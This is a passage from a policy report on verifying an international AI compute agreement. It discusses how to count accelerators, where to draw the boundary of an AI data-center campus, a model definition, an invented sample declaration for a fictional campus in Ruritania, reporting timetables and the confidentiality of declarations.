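Misreading the unit being counted can cause a much larger error. Crusoe announced that each Abilene building could operate "up to 50,000 NVIDIA GB200 NVL72s". An NVL72 is a rack of 72 accelerators, so the literal total would be 3.6 million per building. A GB200 is a module with two accelerators, so if Crusoe meant modules, the total would be 100,000. Epoch AI has found that companies usually mean individual accelerators, which would make the figure 50,000. The power figures support this interpretation, since 100,000 accelerators would have only about 1 kW each, while NVIDIA's standard allocation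 for this type of rack works out to 1.7 kW per accelerator, even without the network equipment outside the rack.

### Why installed power is not a count

Installed power limits how many accelerators can run at once, but a campus may have far fewer. Some racks may be empty, and Epoch AI assumes that about 76% of those at Horinger are in use, based on a report about the surrounding area. Operators also keep some power in reserve for failures and expansion, and some halls may contain ordinary servers. Average consumption is typically 60% to 80% of capacity, according to Epoch AI, so even an electricity meter would not show the number of accelerators.

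A campus can also have more accelerators than the central estimate suggests, because an operator could cap their power, as NVIDIA did in its test, and fit more into the same supply. For a cautious upper limit, an inspector should therefore use the lowest plausible power per accelerator. NVIDIA also tested GB200 racks at 90 kW, or about 1.43 kW per accelerator with network equipment. In an efficient building, that would allow about 58,000 accelerators per 100 MW, 70% more than the central estimate.

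Even this limit would not cover accelerators that are switched off, because a warehouse could hold thousands of them in boxes without using noticeable power. If an agreement capped the number of accelerators a state possessed, inspectors would have to look inside the warehouse.

A count of accelerators would still not show how much computing the campus could do. Horinger, which uses Huawei's accelerators, has the equivalent of about 480 H100s per megawatt of IT power, while Abilene has about 1,240. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranks Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, first in November 2026, with 1,037 MW, but Abilene has more computing capacity with 824 MW. Verifying a limit on computing would therefore require knowing the model of each accelerator as well as the number.

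### What the accelerators are computing

The same accelerators can train a new model one week and answer users' questions the next. SpaceX reported in its filing that it was training its Grok-5 model at Colossus 2 while renting capacity at its two campuses to Anthropic, a competing AI company. Anthropic's share was about 325,000 accelerators. SpaceX could move some capacity back to its own projects if necessary, and this would not necessarily change anything visible from above.

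Detailed power measurements might provide some clues, because training and answering questions use electricity in different patterns. But a state hiding a training run could try to imitate the pattern of permitted work. Scher and Thiergart think that identifying an accelerator's activity from its power use is likely to be difficult when a well-resourced state is trying to deceive inspectors. It might be feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code, which would let them learn the power pattern of each kind of work.

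Baker and colleagues suggest a more limited role for power meters. Inspectors would check a state's declared computing jobs, for example by repeating parts of them on trusted computers, and then use the meters to estimate whether those jobs accounted for all the computing the data center had done.

The accounting would have to be very precise to enforce a limit as low as the draft treaty's 10^24 operations. Abilene can perform about 2 × 10^21 operations a second with the low-precision arithmetic common in AI training. Running at half speed, 1% of its accelerators would reach the limit in about 28 hours, so an inspector who had accounted for 99% of the campus's computing that month could still miss a training run of that size.

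## Rules for drawing the boundary of an AI campus

An AI campus would need to contain a core installation, as a nuclear site does, and the natural choice is a declarable cluster, meaning one large enough to trigger duties under the agreement. Without that requirement, any warehouse with a substation beside it could count as a campus.

Published proposals suggest several sizes for such a cluster but offer less guidance on the land and buildings around it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires states to keep covered clusters in declared facilities, but none of its 20 definitions explains where a facility ends.

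### The cluster at the core

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements or for ways to verify them. Only four set computing thresholds. Three of these, all from 2025, limit both the speed of a cluster and the size of a training run: the draft by Scher and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre.

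The table shows where oversight would begin under each of the three proposals. The conversions assume that all three count operations in the same 16-bit format and that the cluster uses hardware like Abilene's.

| Proposal | Oversight begins at | H100s | Modern 72-accelerator racks | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | More than 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | A tenth of a rack | 13 kW |
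| Miotti and colleagues | 10^17 operations a second | 100 | Just over half a rack | 80 kW |
| Aguirre | 10^18 operations a second | 1,000 | Six racks | 800 kW |

Miotti and colleagues would also ban outright any cluster faster than about 10,000 H100s, and Aguirre would ban any faster than about 100,000. A single building at Abilene would exceed both limits.

A low power threshold could make a great many data centers count as campuses. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide were above 10 MW, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. By the same estimate, 10,000 to 30,000 were above 0.1 MW, enough for about 100 H100s. Most of these would not have been AI campuses, since work other than AI used over 80% of data centers' electricity in 2024, according to Scher and Thiergart. But companies have built many AI data centers since then.

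The draft by Scher and colleagues also has to say which chips belong to the same cluster. It counts chips together if they meet any one of three conditions:

- They are physically co-located.
- The total bandwidth between their servers exceeds 25 gigabits per second, which is faster than internet connections outside data centers.
- A network lets them work on the same task.

A cluster can exceed the limit through its memory as well as its speed. The memory limit is 1,280 GB, the total for 16 H100s, and is meant to make it harder to spread a training run over many small clusters. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so 1,280 GB would hold a model with roughly 80 billion parameters. The memory limit also makes the trigger stricter for newer hardware. Five of NVIDIA's B300 accelerators, with 288 GB each, would exceed it.

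Under the first condition, a landlord could have a covered cluster without owning any chips. If two companies rent rooms in the same building and each installs 12 H100s, the building has 24, even though neither company has more than 16.

The draft is less clear about two buildings on one campus, because it does not define "co-located" and its example is three servers in the same building. If the term applied only within a building, an operator could put 16 unconnected H100s in each of 20 buildings without creating a covered cluster. The draft forbids states from breaking up clusters to avoid the rules, but inspectors would have to show that the 320 chips had been part of a larger cluster or would otherwise have been.

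Counting all the accelerators on a campus together would close this gap, but that rule is circular. The accelerators could not be counted until the campus had a boundary, and whether there was a campus would depend on the count. An agreement therefore needs a way to add up accelerators in neighboring buildings without relying on the campus boundary.

### Property lines and fences

The simplest boundary is the edge of the operator's land, which land records usually show. Everything inside it would need a description, including warehouses with no obvious connection to the data halls.

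At Colossus 2, a property line around the data halls would miss the gas turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The first 27 turbines could generate 495 MW, according to the NAACP's *60 Day Notice of Intent to Sue*. Mississippi later approved 41 turbines with 1.2 GW of capacity (E&E News, *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*), about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

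An operator can also change a property line by selling a strip of land or buying the next plot through another company, and can move a fence even more easily.

In Southaven, xAI's turbines stood on flatbed trailers, so Mississippi classed them as mobile and let the company run them for up to a year without an air permit, according to Canary Media's *Elon Musk's xAI adds more unpermitted gas generators for data centers*. A boundary rule that applied only to permanent buildings could similarly miss chips housed in movable containers. About 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-meter container with no noticeable cooling equipment outside, according to Koopmanschap and Barten.

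### Ownership and control

A rule based on common control would put the Southaven plant on the same campus as the data halls. The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) identifies the plant's owner as MZX Tech, a wholly owned subsidiary of xAI, which SpaceX acquired in early 2026. Company records would be enough to connect them.

They would not be enough in San Antonio, Texas. E&E News' *Greens threaten lawsuit over two Texas data centers* reports that Vantage Data Centers is developing two campuses there and that a separate company, VoltaGrid, provides the on-site power. *Data Center/Gas-Fired Power Plant* (Wright, 2026) lists the plants' capacity as 423 MW of gas and 454 MW of diesel backup.

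In July 2026, three environmental groups announced that they intended to sue. WilmerHale's *Islanded, But Not Unregulated or Unchallenged* (2026) summarizes their argument that the developers had improperly divided one large source of pollution into several smaller ones. A large source needs stricter pollution controls and a public hearing, so a company, like a nuclear operator, can benefit from drawing a small boundary.

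The dispute depends on what US law counts as a single source. According to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), in EPA's *"Adjacent" Guidance*, activities form a single source if they meet three conditions:

- They are under common control.
- They are on contiguous or adjacent properties.
- They belong to the same major industrial group.

Two of these conditions could help the San Antonio developers. Vantage and VoltaGrid are separate companies, and EPA's *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers* refers developers to a 2018 letter that defines control narrowly, as the power to dictate decisions that affect another company's compliance with air pollution rules. A contract to buy electricity might not give the buyer that power. Data centers and power plants also belong to different industrial groups.

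Earthjustice's *Acid Rain Program and "Islanded" Power Generation Facilities* (2026), a September letter to the EPA from two environmental organizations, contains a counterargument to the last point. It quotes the agency's 1980 statement that a source includes its support facilities even if they have a different industrial code. The letter applies this to a gas plant that would serve only the data center next door. Such a plant is close to the Additional Protocol's idea of an essential service.

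An AI agreement should not need the industry condition, because the agreement is meant to cover support buildings that do different work from the data halls. It should also not require common control, because an operator could sell a warehouse to a friendly company, lease it back and keep using it as before.

Common control alone is also too broad. It would combine a company's campuses, offices and factories across the country into one site, so the US test also requires adjacency.

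Publishing a test can also help companies plan around it. The law firm Gibson Dunn says in *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource for Data Centers* that the EPA's collected guidance explains how to keep the emissions of nearby sites under common control from being counted together. The operator of an AI campus could plan around a precise boundary rule in the same way.

### Distance

US regulators and courts have disagreed over whether "adjacent" means close together or working together. In the Summit Petroleum case, the EPA treated a gas plant and about 100 wells, spread over some 43 square miles (110 km²), as a single source because they depended on one another. A federal appeals court rejected this in 2012, holding that "adjacent" has its ordinary meaning of physically close. According to a legal commentary on JD Supra, the EPA kept its own interpretation outside that court's jurisdiction.

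The agency later changed its position. *Interpreting "Adjacent" for New Source Review and Title V Source Determinations* (Idsal, 2019) bases adjacency on physical proximity for every industry except oil and gas. The National Tribal Air Association had warned in its *Draft Guidance Interpreting Adjacent Fact Sheet* (2018) that the draft could let companies structure projects to avoid the stricter permits.

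For oil and gas, EPA (2016) used both distance and function to define a single source. Equipment under common control belongs to one source if it is on the same site, or on sites that share equipment and are within a quarter of a mile (400 m) of each other. Inspectors could check the distance on a map and look for the shared equipment on site.

An operator could avoid this rule by building 450 meters away, and there is no obvious engineering reason to choose one distance over another. Chilled water is more expensive to pump through a longer pipe, so a cooling plant will usually be close to the halls, but a power plant can be many kilometers away. The nuclear guidelines include only an indirect example: Ruritania left its cask warehouses off its site, apparently because 2.4 km was too far.

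If each building added to the campus could bring in others within 400 meters, a row of buildings could extend the campus indefinitely. Measuring the 400 meters only from the buildings that house the cluster would prevent this.

### Shared power and cooling

A hidden cluster needs electricity and cooling, and the easiest source of both is the equipment that already serves the data halls. A rule based on shared power and cooling would therefore include an office that takes chilled water from the campus. It would also include the San Antonio gas plants, whoever owned them.

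An operator could get around the rule by giving the hidden cluster its own power supply and chillers. These would be easy to notice if they served thousands of accelerators, but not if they served a single rack.

The main difficulty is that the public grid connects nearly everything. If a substation supplies both a campus and a town, a rule that includes everything on a shared power supply would make the town part of the campus. The rule should therefore apply only to private supplies, meaning the cables, pipes and generators on the campus's side of its connection to the public network. The site description could still need an entry for the substation, but not for its other customers.

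Some new power plants avoid this problem because they have no grid connection. In a July 2026 memorandum, the EPA used the example of a planned plant of about 500 MW that would supply only an adjacent data center with a different owner. An inspector could be confident that the plant was part of the campus, because the data halls could not run without it and it would have no other customers.

A rule based on shared power can also join sites that are far apart. Canary Media reports that the Southaven turbines serve both of xAI's Memphis data centers, although the NAACP's complaint connects the turbines only with Colossus 2. If both data centers use the plant, this rule would make Colossus 1, Colossus 2 and the plant a single campus. The plant is several miles from Colossus 1, and the land between them is full of homes, schools and businesses.

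### Network connections

Companies already use data centers in different places for the same training run. Scher and Thiergart point out that Google trained its Gemini Ultra model on accelerators in multiple data centers. In November 2025, Microsoft announced that it had connected its new Fairwater data center in Atlanta to the one in Wisconsin, about 1,000 km away, to use them together for training.

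A rule based on network connections would treat the two Fairwater data centers, in Wisconsin and Atlanta, as one campus. No useful site map could cover both, and an inspector in Atlanta could not be expected to reach a building in Wisconsin at two hours' notice. The rule does have some logic, because the two sites together can do a training run faster than either could alone.

Network connections are more useful for deciding which clusters should trigger duties, because a state could split a training run among several small clusters. Scher and Thiergart think a state determined to break an agreement could easily afford this, even if it made the run 30% more expensive. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares the tactic to splitting up bank transactions to stay below a reporting limit.

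A bandwidth limit may not work for long. The same paper cites research in which large-scale training needed only about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between chips. If such methods become common, the draft treaty's limit of 25 gigabits per second could miss clusters that are training a model together, but a much lower limit would include ordinary office connections. An operator could also install a faster link after the inspectors left.

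*The Closing Window* (2026) considers several other responses to training across small clusters:

- A limit on the memory of unmonitored clusters.
- A lower limit on their size, which would make monitoring more intrusive.
- Help from internet providers in looking for suspicious data traffic, although a skilled adversary might be able to disguise it.
- Investigations by intelligence agencies.

None of these requires a larger campus. It would be enough for each campus's declaration to name the other places that work with it.

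### Function

An AI agreement could follow the Additional Protocol's pattern by starting with the data halls and adding neighboring buildings that provide or use essential services. The campus would then include the San Antonio gas plants, even though they have a separate owner, and a building with several tenants would count as one building.

The word "essential" would cause more trouble for an AI campus than for a nuclear site. A strict reading would include the outdoor cooling fans but leave out warehouses and offices, which inspectors have more reason to visit.

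The words "or use" solve much of this problem. An office with a hidden rack would need power, and probably cooling and a data connection. If the campus supplied any of these, the office would be using the campus's services. But the test would miss an office with its own supply from the public grid. It would also miss accelerators in boxes, which use no services. A definition for AI campuses should therefore name storage and repair buildings.

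The table applies each rule to the real cases and to two typical ones. The results are interpretations, and some depend on details the companies have not published.

| Rule | Southaven gas plant | San Antonio gas plants | Building with several tenants | Substation shared with a town | The two Fairwater data centers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property line | Outside | Depends on who owns each plot | One campus | Outside if the utility owns the land | Two campuses |
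| Common control | Inside | Probably outside | Could be several campuses | Outside | One campus |
| Within 400 m | Probably outside | Probably inside | One campus | Inside if close enough | Two campuses |
| Shared private power or cooling | Inside | Inside | One campus | Inside if it feeds the private supply | Two campuses |
| Network connection | Outside | Outside | Depends on the cables | Outside | One campus |
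| Function, close to the core | Outside if too far away | Inside | One campus | Inside if close enough | Two campuses |

No single rule produces a sensible boundary in every column. A rule combining function and distance comes closest, provided the state must also name the power plant in Southaven and the connection between the Fairwater data centers.

### Chemical plants and European data centers

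The Chemical Weapons Convention divides a chemical works into three levels, which could also be used to define an AI campus. A "unit" is the combination of equipment that makes, processes or consumes a chemical. A "plant" is a relatively self-contained area or building with one or more units. A "plant site" is one or more plants under one operational control, plus shared infrastructure such as offices, repair shops, utilities and warehouses.

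In the terms of the Chemical Weapons Convention, an AI campus would be the plant site, each data hall a plant and each cluster a unit. Each level could have its own duties. The state might report serial numbers for the cluster and power and cooling capacity for the data hall, but only a short description of the cafeteria. The convention lists warehouses and repair shops as parts of a plant site, which avoids disputes over whether they are essential.

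The requirement of "one operational control" would transfer less well. Crusoe, Oracle and OpenAI could give different answers about who controls the Abilene site. Elsewhere, an operator could set up the contracts so that control appeared divided.

The European Union's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive already imposes a reporting duty on data centers with at least 500 kW of installed IT power. It defines a data center as a structure, or group of structures, that houses and operates computer systems and associated equipment. With hardware like Abilene's, 500 kW could run about 620 H100-equivalents. The EU's threshold would therefore include clusters that reached Aguirre's trigger of 1,000 H100s, but it could exclude those that only just reached the lower triggers.

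The EU's definition does not specify which structures belong to the same group. This matters little for an energy-efficiency law, because leaving out an office would hardly change a data center's reported electricity use, but it could matter for an AI agreement. The directive also exempts data centers that serve only defense or civil protection. An AI agreement with the same exemption would leave states an obvious place to put a prohibited cluster.

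### A model definition

The following definition was written for this report and does not come from a treaty or published proposal. It uses both function and distance, and the 1 km distance is a placeholder for negotiators to change.

1. **Core.** The core of a campus is every building that houses all or part of a declarable cluster. Accelerators count whether or not they are running, and whoever owns them. Accelerators in different buildings count together if the buildings are less than 1 km apart and share an owner, an operator, or a private supply of power, cooling or data.
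2. **Co-located services.** The campus includes the plot of land around each core building and everything on it. It also includes any structure within 1 km of a core building that supplies the core with power, cooling, water or data, draws on the core's private supply of any of these, or stores, tests or repairs accelerators. Ownership, fences, roads and internal borders make no difference. Basements, containers and trailers count as structures.
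3. **Linked outside locations.** The state names any more distant plant that mainly serves the campus, and any other place whose accelerators have worked on a training run with the core since the last declaration. It does not have to describe each building there. A place with its own declarable cluster is a separate campus and needs its own declaration.
4. **Exclusions.** The state explains why it has left out any building that adjoins the campus, faces it across a road or was part of it in an earlier declaration.
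5. **End of a campus.** A campus remains a campus until inspectors confirm that no declarable cluster is left and that the state has accounted for the accelerators.

Under this definition, the state would describe the San Antonio gas plants building by building. If the Southaven plant is more than 1 km from the data halls, the state would only have to name it. A substation beside the campus would need an entry even if it also supplied a town. The town's homes would not need one, because they do not draw on the campus's private supply. The two Fairwater data centers would be separate campuses, and the state would name each one in the other's declaration.

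The rule for adding up accelerators would also cover the 20 buildings with 16 H100s each, as long as they are close together and have something in common. It would not combine the chips of unrelated companies just because their offices are in the same business park. But the rule depends on finding out who owns and operates each building, which a state could hide behind shell companies.

The last paragraph is more lenient than the nuclear rule, under which a plant remains part of a site until its essential equipment is gone or no longer works. Removing the power and cooling from a data hall would be wasteful, because the owner could use them for ordinary computing. But someone could quickly fill the hall with accelerators again. The draft by Scher and colleagues would help, because it requires 14 days' notice before a state moves AI chips. It also treats broken or surplus chips as working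 ones until the coalition's technical body certifies their destruction.

An operator could still put a warehouse 1.1 km from the core, connect it to the public grid and leave it off the site map. The state would not have to explain the omission, because the warehouse would not adjoin the campus. If the rule set a larger distance, the operator could build just beyond it. An agreement would therefore also need a version of the Additional Protocol's Article 2.b.(ii), which lets the IAEA ask about places outside a site that might be related to it.

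### The case for a narrower line

The best argument for drawing a smaller campus is that inspectors are looking for AI chips rather than buildings. Scher and Thiergart recommend concentrating on the chips because fewer than 20 factories are needed to produce them, and a state that had the chips could hide a cluster of 5,000 fairly easily. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require a register of the chips in every covered cluster, with serial numbers where available, updated at least every 90 days. If the register were complete, no annex could hold a secret cluster, so describing the annexes in detail would add little.

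A narrow boundary would also affect fewer people who have nothing to do with AI, such as a utility's other customers or the owner of the building next door. Governments may be reluctant to impose duties even on companies that are involved in AI. In June 2026, the US Justice Department asked to intervene in the NAACP's air pollution lawsuit over the Southaven turbines to end it, according to Crowell & Moring's *EPA Hands Over AI Data Center Regulation to States and Communities*. A government that protected an AI power plant from a lawsuit by its own citizens might be even less willing to open the plant to foreign inspectors.

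A narrower model definition could include an annex only if it had enough power and cooling to run a declarable cluster. If clusters had to be declared from 1,000 H100s upward, an annex would need about 800 kW for the computing equipment alone. Most offices, security gates and cafeterias would have less than that, so the state could leave them out.

### The case for a wider line

With a trigger of 16 H100s, the same test would exclude very little, because many ordinary commercial buildings could supply another 13 kW. The chip register is also unlikely to be complete at first. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that on the order of a million accelerators could have no traceable owner in public data. Satellite images would not fill the gap, because a single rack can be installed in an annex without any change visible from above.

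A wider boundary would add little work for plainly irrelevant buildings. The European Commission accepts a description as short as "parking shelter" for some structures on a nuclear site, and arguing about whether to exclude a shelter could take longer than listing it. A wider boundary also removes the incentive to move a suspicious activity next door, a weakness Iraq exploited at Tuwaitha.

The choice therefore depends mostly on the trigger. The narrower definition would probably be enough if the trigger were thousands of accelerators. If it were 16, the wider definition would be better, although someone could still put 17 H100s in an ordinary building far from any campus.

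Negotiators could also separate the duty to describe buildings from the right to enter them at short notice. A state might accept a map that includes the outer buildings if inspectors needed a specific reason to visit them. The Additional Protocol links the duty and the right, so an owner who objects to visits also has a reason to dispute the map.

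## A sample declaration for an AI campus

Eastfield is an invented campus in Ruritania, the fictional state from the IAEA's guidelines. It has four data halls, each with 100 MW for computing equipment, and the usual support buildings. Its accelerators are like Abilene's, so each is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. Ruritania belongs to a fictional AI agreement under which a cluster must be declared once it reaches the equivalent of 1,000 H100s.

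Like the nuclear form, this one has one row per structure. It adds columns for the companies involved, power, cooling, network links and managed access. The model definition determines which structures need a row.

### Inside, linked or left out

The four halls are the core of the campus. The accelerators in H-4 count even though technicians are still fitting out the hall and have not switched them on. Ruritania also has to describe the cooling yard, network building, warehouse and office, whatever they contain, because they stand on the same plot as the halls.

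The gas plant is across a public road and belongs to a power company. It is still part of the campus, because it is only 200 m from the nearest hall and supplies the halls with power. The substation is part of the campus too, although it also supplies a nearby town.

The warehouse is also a core building. It stores 144 spare accelerators, which count together with those in the halls because the same company operates both buildings. The definition's 1 km distance therefore applies around the warehouse too, which would give an operator who wanted a small campus a reason to keep its spares in the halls.

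The operator also leases a building 2 km away, connected to the campus by a private fiber-optic cable. It is too far to be part of Eastfield, but its four racks worked with two of the halls on a training run in August 2026, so Ruritania has to name it as a linked location. The racks hold 288 accelerators, equal to 720 H100s. If the trigger were 16 H100s, the building would be a separate campus with its own declaration. Epoch AI would probably count it as part of Eastfield, because its database generally groups buildings less than 10 km apart if they share an operator or hardware owner.

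Ruritania leaves out a furniture store across the road from the campus, and the definition requires Ruritania to explain why. In an attached note, it states that the store buys power and water from the public networks, has no private cable or pipe to the campus and does not handle accelerators.

The invented declaration describes Eastfield as of 1 December 2026:

| Identifier | Size | Use | Contents | Operator and tenant | Maximum power supply | Cooling capacity | Network links | Managed access |
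|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-1 | One floor, 40,000 m² | Data hall | 625 racks, 45,000 accelerators | Campus operator; tenant A | 100 MW | 110 MW, from C-1 | H-2, N-1 | Rack aisles |
| H-2 | One floor, 40,000 m² | Data hall | 625 racks, 45,000 accelerators | Campus operator; tenant A | 100 MW | 110 MW, from C-1 | H-1, N-1 | Rack aisles |
| H-3 | One floor, 40,000 m² | Data hall | 625 racks, 45,000 accelerators | Campus operator; tenant B | 100 MW | 110 MW, from C-1 | N-1 | Rack aisles |
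| H-4 | One floor, 40,000 m² | Data hall, due to start on 1 March 2027 | 90 racks, 6,480 accelerators, switched off | Campus operator; tenant A from March 2027 | 100 MW | 110 MW, from C-1 | None yet | None |
| C-1 | Yard, 30,000 m² | Cooling for the halls | Chillers, dry coolers, pumps | Campus operator | 100 MW | 440 MW | Control cables | None |
| S-1 | Yard, 10,000 m² | Substation for the campus and a town | Transformers, switchgear | Grid company | Delivers 400 MW to the campus | None | Control cables | Control room |
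| G-1 | Yard and control building, 15,000 m² | Gas plant for the campus | Ten turbines | Power company | Delivers 200 MW | Own units, for the turbines | Control cables | Control room |
| N-1 | One floor, 800 m² | Network building | Switches, no accelerators | Campus operator | 2 MW | 2 MW, own units | H-1, H-2, H-3, O-1, W-1, L-1, public internet | Cable room |
| W-1 | One floor, 12,000 m² | Warehouse and repair shop | Parts, 144 spare accelerators, test stand for five racks | Campus operator | 5 MW | 1 MW, own units; no pipe to C-1 | N-1 | Tenants' parts |
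| O-1 | Three floors, 4,000 m² | Office | Apparent from use | Campus operator; tenant A on one floor | 1 MW | 1 MW, own units | N-1 | Tenant A's floor |
| L-1 (linked location) | Not required | Computing, 2 km away | Accelerators that trained with H-1 and H-2 | Campus operator, as leaseholder | Not required | Not required | N-1, by private fiber | Not required |

### The questions behind the columns

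The entries for size, use and contents come from the nuclear form. They are worth keeping because outsiders can misjudge what is inside a data center. Epoch AI's analysts, for example, had assumed that five ordinary data centers and a tent at Prometheus, Meta's campus in Ohio, held AI chips. An industry expert corrected them in April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*. Excluding those buildings lowered the estimate of the campus's final capacity from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100s.

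The operator and tenant column shows who can explain what the accelerators are doing and which accelerators count together. In Abilene, Crusoe built the campus that OpenAI uses, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that Crusoe is now working with Microsoft on the 900 MW site next door. Under the model definition, the two sites could be a single campus if Crusoe operates both, but they would be separate campuses if each tenant operates its own and the sites share no private supplies.

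Inspectors can use a building's maximum power supply to work out how many accelerators it could run. The warehouse at Eastfield has a 5 MW supply, which could run about 1,700 accelerators. Its test stand needs only about 700 kW, and its lights and forklift chargers should not need much more. There may be an innocent reason for the extra capacity, such as a plan to test more racks at once, and the form gives inspectors grounds to ask about it.

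The campus-wide figures should also be consistent with each other. The substation and gas plant can deliver 600 MW to Eastfield, while the declared structures can use 508 MW. The operator may be keeping the other 92 MW in reserve, but that power could also supply about 31,000 accelerators in a building that Ruritania left out of the declaration.

A building's cooling limits how many accelerators it can run for more than a few minutes. The warehouse has 1 MW of cooling, enough for seven racks. It could not run most of the 1,700 accelerators, but it could still run a declarable cluster, because seven racks are equivalent to about 1,260 H100s. Inspectors would also want to confirm that no pipe connects the warehouse to the cooling yard.

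Analysts can compare a declared cooling figure with satellite images. Epoch AI says its estimates were nearly perfect in the two cases where it knew the true cooling capacity. Two cases are too few to prove much, but they suggest that a very inaccurate declaration might be noticeable.

Network links show which buildings could work on the same training run. *Meta's GB200 cluster* (Lockwood, 2026) describes a single cluster of 83,000 accelerators that Meta has spread across five buildings, each with four data halls. An inspector who looked at one building without knowing about the links would see only about a fifth of the cluster.

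This column also covers a gap in the model definition. If the leased building had never joined a training run, Ruritania would not have to name it as a linked location. But the network building's entry would still show a private cable leading there, and inspectors could ask what was at the other end.

The managed access column lists what inspectors need to negotiate before a visit. The nuclear form puts requests for managed access in the building's description, where they are easy to overlook. The IAEA wants to receive proposed arrangements as soon as possible for places on a site where a state sees a continuing need for restrictions. An AI form could therefore require those arrangements as an attachment.

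### How fast campuses change

A yearly update would be too slow for the largest AI campuses. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene's first building was fully operational in late September 2025 and its last two by 1 November 2026, so the campus went from one working building to eight in just over 13 months. Under the nuclear timetable, the update due on 15 May 2026 would have described the campus at the end of 2025, when it had two working buildings and 206 MW of IT power. By November, Abilene had 824 MW, but the next update would not be due for another six months.

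Capacity can grow even faster than that. According to Epoch AI, capacity at Colossus 2 quadrupled in eight months, from the equivalent of 278,000 H100s in October 2025 to 1.1 million in June 2026.

Operators can also put up simple structures quickly. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* describes satellite images from 12 March 2026 that show Meta starting a new group of tents for computing equipment. By 18 May, ten of the 12 tents in that part of the campus had roofs.

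The start of power is a better trigger for a notice than a new roof, because a building with a roof may not have accelerators running. By the end of August the 12 tents looked complete, but none had a working connection to its power plant, and Epoch AI does not expect the last six to start until July 2028. A duty to report each new roof would therefore produce some notices long before there was anything to inspect.

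A conversion may not require a new building. Meta emptied five working data centers and built a single cluster of 129,000 H100s in them, which it says took "a matter of months" (Meta, 2025). If the buildings held no declarable cluster beforehand, no campus declaration would have covered them. A duty to report before switching on accelerators should therefore apply to any building in the country, including those outside declared campuses.

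A campus can also change tenants without any construction. Ji's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* reports that Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to use all of Colossus 1, and that more than 220,000 accelerators were due to become available to it within the month. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* reports that the site's mixture of chips made it unsuitable for training SpaceX's Grok model, and that Anthropic is using it for inference (running finished models). Either company can end the arrangement with 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's stock-market filing, quoted in Willison (2026), so the tenant could change again well before a yearly update.

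### When Ruritania would have to report

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would reveal some of these changes through its chip register and advance notice of chip transfers. But it would not necessarily reveal a change of tenant, because the chips stay where they are.

The invented agreement therefore has three reporting rules:

- At least 30 days before any building first powers a declarable cluster, or part of one, the state reports the date and completes the building's entry.
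- Within 14 days of a change of use, the state sends a new entry. A change of use means that a building switches between storage and computing, receives a different model of accelerator or gets a new tenant with exclusive use of a declarable cluster.
- Once a year, the state updates the whole declaration or confirms that nothing has changed.

The table compares these rules with the nuclear timetable. The Abilene dates are Epoch AI's estimates.

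| Change | Nuclear timetable | Invented agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene's buildings 3 and 4 start, 23 May 2026 | 15 May 2027, 51 weeks afterward | 23 April 2026 |
| Abilene's buildings 5 and 6 start, 10 September 2026 | 15 May 2027, eight months afterward | 11 August 2026 |
| Anthropic takes over Colossus 1, May 2026 | 15 May 2027, about a year afterward | Mid-June 2026 at the latest |
| Eastfield's H-4 starts, 1 March 2027 | 15 May 2028, over 14 months afterward | 30 January 2027 |

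Thirty days' notice should not be difficult for a new building. Epoch AI assumes that operators need about 150 days after finishing the roof to install racks and connect the network, so they should know the starting date well in advance. Operators would also file few notices. Abilene would have needed at most eight in 13 months.

A new tenancy is harder to report in advance because the companies may still be negotiating, and news of a deal could affect share prices. The exclusive-use condition matters because a cloud company may have thousands of customers who rent accelerators for a few hours, and reporting each one would make the important changes hard to find.

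The agreement would need to define when power starts. Epoch AI found that some companies call a data center "operational" when it begins to draw power, while others wait until the computing clusters are online. It had dated Abilene's third and fourth buildings to 1 April 2026, then changed the date to late May after an Oracle post implied that only two buildings were working. Eastfield's operator would therefore have to report the first day any accelerator in the hall receives power, including for tests.

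Even prompt reports would not stop a prohibited training run. At half speed, H-1 could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in about two and a half hours. The reports would keep the list of buildings accurate, but inspectors would need another way to check the work inside them.

### What the file would give away

A saboteur could learn from the Eastfield table that one yard cools all four halls and that one building connects the campus to the public internet. A competitor could learn when tenant A plans to expand and how much power it will have. The IAEA's *Security of Nuclear Information* warns that poorly protected information can help adversaries plan an attack with relatively little effort or risk.

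The danger is greater if the parties to the agreement are rivals. Scher and colleagues see it as an advantage that chips in declared places would be easier to disable if a state kept violating the agreement. A government might reasonably worry that its site maps would help others disable its chips.

Much of the information is already public. Epoch AI publishes estimates of power, computing capacity and cost for 96 AI data centers. An air permit application for Abilene's first two buildings includes blueprints, and SpaceX's filing gives the number of accelerators and the power of its clusters. A company called RAAD filmed the Prometheus campus with an infrared drone in August 2026, and heat from the roof vents suggested which four of six tents were running.

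Operators are less open about other details. Oracle gave no start date for Abilene's last two buildings when it spoke to investors in September 2026, and Epoch AI lists the type of cooling at Prometheus as unknown. The mistake about the five data centers there shows that a building's use can be unclear even when its location and size are public. Keeping Eastfield's location secret would achieve little, but its network links, tenants and future plans would be worth protecting.

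### How the IAEA and governments protect declarations

Article 15 of the Additional Protocol requires the IAEA to protect confidential information, and its Board of Governors periodically reviews how the agency does so. Older safeguards rules, reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), allow staff to share secrets only with the Director General and colleagues he has authorized because they need the information for their work.

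These rules cannot prevent a leak by the government that prepares the declaration. In May 2009, the Government Printing Office accidentally published the draft of the first US declaration on its website. According to *Managing Sensitive Information* (2009), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, the document had 266 pages and 14 diagrams. It identified the building and vaults that held highly enriched uranium at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee.

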